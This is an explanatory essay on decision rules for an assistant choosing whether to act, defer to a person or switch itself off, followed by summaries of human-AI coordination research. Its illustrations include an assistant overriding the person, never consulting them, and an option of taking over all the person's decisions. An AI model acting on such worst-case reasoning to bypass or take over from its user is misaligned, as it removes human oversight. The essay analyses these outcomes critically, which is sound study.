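Suppose an assistant has a plan with a 60% chance of being good. The person gains 2 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. In one of the assistant's two human models, the person judges the plan correctly 90% of the time, and in the other, 55%. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

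| Illustration | Person right 90% of the time | Person right 55% of the time | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Defer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the assistant acts, giving up a possible 0.6 to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.1. Under minimax regret or the even average, it defers. Maximin and minimax regret can also lead to different choices about inference, because the literal assistant always had the better worst case but the pragmatic one sometimes had the smaller maximum regret.

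Averaging doesn't require precise probabilities here. Deferring has the higher average as long as the model in which the person judges better has a probability above one in seven, because the person's average accuracy then exceeds the plan's 60%.

Savage also allows an option that mixes others at random. Under the regret rule, the assistant would then act one time in seven and defer otherwise, which lowers the largest regret from 0.1 to 0.086. This gain is small, and the assistant would be choosing at random whether to consult its user, so the examples below leave out such mixtures unless noted.

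The two rules that favoured deferring can also lead to different choices. If the assistant is 95% sure that the person is the poorer judge, acting averages 0.4 and deferring 0.335, so averaging now favours acting. Minimax regret still favours deferring because it ignores how likely each model is. Savage makes a similar complaint about using the rule in a committee whose members disagree about the probabilities. He calls it "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence however many members hold it.

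### What the worst case ranges over

Now suppose the person is the same as before, but the assistant is also unsure whether its plan has a 60% or a 30% chance of being good.

| Illustration: chance the plan is good, chance the person is right | Act | Defer | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 90% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60%, 55% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 30%, 90% | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 30%, 55% | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
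| **Worst payoff** | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| **Even average** | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |

Under maximin, the assistant now switches itself off, while under minimax regret and the even average it still defers. Maximin led it to override the person in the first example, and neither maximin choice is due to a change in the person.

The worst case could also be taken over actual outcomes instead of probabilities. Acting could then lose 2 because the plan might turn out badly, and deferring could lose 2 because the person might allow a bad plan. Maximin therefore selects switching off, however good the plan and the person probably are. The largest regret is 2 for all three options. If the assistant may randomize, minimax regret leads it to toss a coin between acting and switching off, and never to consult the person.

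"Safe in the worst case" is a usable instruction only once someone specifies which cases count. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if applying maximin to some set C, but C comes from that person's own preferences, so the theorem doesn't determine which cases to include. Two cautious designers could follow the rule faithfully with different sets and build assistants that treat the same person in opposite ways.

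Minimax regret is also sensitive to which cases are listed. If the first example included a third human model, in which the person is always wrong, deferring would have a value of −0.8 under that model. The largest regret from deferring would rise to 1.2, and the rule would switch to acting. If the new model were instead given a probability of 1% and the values were averaged, the result would hardly change. Deferring would still have an average value of 0.64, compared with 0.4 for acting.

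### The case against worst-case rules

Savage's main objection to maximin is that it can make evidence useless. Suppose someone has a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. The maximin choice is to replace it, and no test that might pass a defective ladder can change that. Under minimax regret, a test can change the choice, because the largest regret is 2 for replacing the ladder, 9 for using it untested, and 0.9 for following a test that is right 90% of the time.

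Suppose the assistant knows that the person judges plans correctly 90% of the time, but has no idea how likely its own plan is to be good. A good plan gains 2, a bad one loses 2, and switching off scores 0. If the plan is bad, deferring loses 0.2 on average, because the person will sometimes allow it. An assistant following maximin would therefore switch off, even if the person were right 99.9% of the time. An assistant following minimax regret would defer, because the largest regret is 0.2 for deferring and 2 for either acting without asking or switching off. When it knows this little about its plan, it would defer to anyone who does better than a coin toss.

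Maximin favours switching off partly because doing nothing scores 0 in every case in the tables. But for a driverless car in the fast lane, stopping abruptly may be the worst option. In other settings, an assistant that does nothing is harmless but useless, and people will replace it with one that takes more risks.

Minimax regret can also lead to doing nothing. Savage describes a manufacturer of paper napkins who doesn't know how the public will react to different levels of quality. Applied strictly, the rule would take the manufacturer out of the napkin business. The rule also makes no use of common knowledge. Savage imagines an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although anyone at the time would have been glad to bet the other way.

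The strangest objection, which Savage credits to Herman Chernoff, is that adding an option can change the rule's choice among the others. In the first example, suppose the assistant could also take over all the person's other decisions, which would gain 1 if the person is the poorer judge and lose 4 if they are the better one:

| Illustration | Regret if the person is right 90% of the time | Regret if the person is right 55% of the time |
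|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Defer | 0 | 0.7 |
| Switch off | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Take over everything | 5.0 | 0 |

Once the drastic option is available, the rule makes the assistant act instead of asking, even though the assistant rejects that option. This wouldn't happen if the assistant chose by average value, because the average value of asking doesn't depend on the other options.

Savage concludes that minimax regret is a rule of thumb that shouldn't be expected to find the best option. He finds it acceptable when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what the alternatives risk in cases that are at least somewhat credible. Deferring in the first example may qualify, since its largest regret is 0.1, compared with 0.6 for acting. But somebody still has to decide which human models are credible, which is already much of what assigning probabilities involves.

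### Perfect opponents and perfect partners

Designers of game-playing AI often assume a perfect opponent, and this is a safe assumption in a zero-sum game. It is tempting to treat a perfect partner as an equally safe one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why it isn't. Let u(a, h) be the AI's payoff when it makes move a and the human replies with h. Whatever the reply,

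min over h′ of u(a, h′) ≤ u(a, h) ≤ max over h′ of u(a, h′)

If an AI plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only raise its score above what it expected, whereas if it plans for a perfect partner, the partner's mistakes can only lower it. In Carroll and colleagues' two small examples, an AI that expects 3 against an opponent gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake, and an AI that expects 8 with a partner gets 1, the worst outcome in the game, when the partner does.

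An assistant that uses maximin in effect treats the person as a perfect opponent. It is guaranteed a minimum outcome, but it has to assume that someone who shares its goal will do everything possible to frustrate that goal.

Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of overestimating a partner in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then serve it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one program to imitate the players in half the data, and a second program on the other half to stand in for a new person.

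Some AI cooks were trained by playing with themselves or with a small population of other AI cooks, so they learned to play as if their partners played the same way. They scored very well with each other and far worse with the human stand-in. An AI cook trained with the first human imitation did much better with the stand-in, although the imitation was crude and sometimes got stuck.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of AI cook. The cook that had practised with the imitation scored higher overall than the one trained with itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained in a population (p < 0.01). It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better rival in the other two. The self-trained cooks seem to have failed by overestimating people. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was busy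 filling the other pot. In another they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The advantage was smaller than in simulation, possibly because real people learned to work around an inflexible partner. The analysis also left out 41 games in which people didn't seem to be cooperating and often appeared to be testing what would break the AI. With those games included, the advantage over the self-trained cook was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Real users will include people like these, so assuming that everyone is trying to do the task is another way to overestimate users.

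A slightly wrong human model can also fail badly. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning algorithm the first imitation as its human model and paired it with the second. The planner and its partner often got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers had made both imitations always take their most likely move. The planner therefore had no reason to prepare for any other move, and nothing broke the loop.

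Later work has mostly tried to prepare AI cooks for a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four AI cooks with 25 people in one kitchen. Only the cook trained on a variety of conventions scored above 3.25, the average with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

Practice partners need to vary in what they want as well as how they play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and starts making tomato soup. An AI cook whose practice partners had all used high-scoring strategies added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. In *CooT* (2025), the AI learns to coordinate with a new partner during play, an approach Carroll and colleagues also suggested.

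### Planning around people who avoid risk

People's suboptimal choices are often predictable, and an assistant can plan for them. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues had people build a tower of cups alongside a robot arm. A stable tower earned a certain 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points but fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. A robot that modelled people as noisily rational predicted that they would build the unstable tower and reached for the cups it needed, but people built the stable one in 75% of trials.

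Lowering β would not have fixed this robot's model. The unstable tower has the higher average, so a noisily rational person chooses the stable one less than half the time, or exactly half at β = 0. Kwon and colleagues instead used *prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both payoffs and probabilities. For example, if people value points by their square root, the stable tower is worth 4.5 to them and the unstable one 2.0. Choosing the stable tower need not be a mistake, as with the gambles that language models had to predict.

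In a laboratory test with ten people, the robot that used this model got in the way less. The teams finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both), but people's preference for working with it was not quite statistically significant. In a separate driving survey, most people said they would stop at a yellow light even though it had only a 5% chance of turning red before they got through and driving on had the higher expected payoff.

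Kwon and colleagues stress that predicting people's caution is different from making the robot cautious. A robot that planned for the worst might avoid every cup the person could conceivably want, so it would never get in the way but would build little.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that starts out knowing neither the goals nor the biases of the person it helps. It assigns probabilities to many combinations of the two, averages over the combinations when choosing what to suggest, and updates the probabilities according to whether the person takes the advice. It also favors suggestions that people with different goals or biases would respond to differently, because the response will improve its later advice.

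In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, this assistant helped more than one that ignored biases, and more than systems that first learned the person's goals and then decided for them. De Peuter and Kaski argue that a system that acts alone has to be more risk-averse than one that advises, because nobody can reject its bad ideas. A designer can therefore reduce the need for worst-case planning by letting the person make the final decision, provided the person is good enough at spotting bad advice. A version that could both advise and act earned more than advice alone, but lost some of the protection of having a person who could reject its bad ideas.

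### What an assistant can guarantee over many rounds

An assistant that works with someone repeatedly can learn from the results, and regret then means something slightly different. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance game with T rounds. In each round, the person makes a move, the assistant responds, and both learn the reward, which is between 0 and 1. The person's wishes can change in any way between rounds, as long as the sequence of wishes doesn't depend on how the two play.

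The benchmark is the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, one for each player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total reward with 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that benchmark. They give efficient algorithms for both players. Over T rounds, the shortfall from this target grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 a round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57.

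If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person tell the assistant to change strategy, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the average shortfall then takes four times as many rounds, rather than 16 times as many without the code.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63% in every game, unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomized algorithms exist for a huge class of hard problems, which few computer scientists expect. A person with k possible moves can prompt at most k different responses. Choosing the k responses that satisfy the most wishes is like choosing sites for k fire stations to cover as many houses as possible, and it is already known to be hard to guarantee much more than 63% of the best possible coverage.

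The limit matters only in large games. If each player has five moves, the assistant has 3,125 possible strategies, and a computer can try them all. With 50 moves each, the assistant has about 10^85.

These guarantees assume a very capable person, who in every round works out a joint plan from the whole history of their wishes and then plays their part in it. An assistant that relied on this would, like the self-trained cooks, be assuming a near-perfect partner.

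The assistant's half of the method requires fewer assumptions. The assistant learns separately how to respond to each of the person's moves, and needs information only about its own options and the rewards. Its results stay close to those of the best responses to what the person actually did, as long as those best responses don't change too often. But it must receive the true reward after every round. If it receives a rating from the person instead, it again depends on what that person noticed and understood.

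The guarantees also fail if wishes can change in response to the play. Suppose the person has three possible wishes but only two moves to signal them, and the assistant scores 1 point for guessing the wish. In hindsight, some pair of strategies would have been right at least two thirds of the time. An adversary who knows the players' methods and chooses each new wish to minimize their score can hold them to half, so they average at least a sixth of a point per round less than that pair, however long they play. People's wishes do change as they use an assistant, though seldom in the way that would lower its score most.
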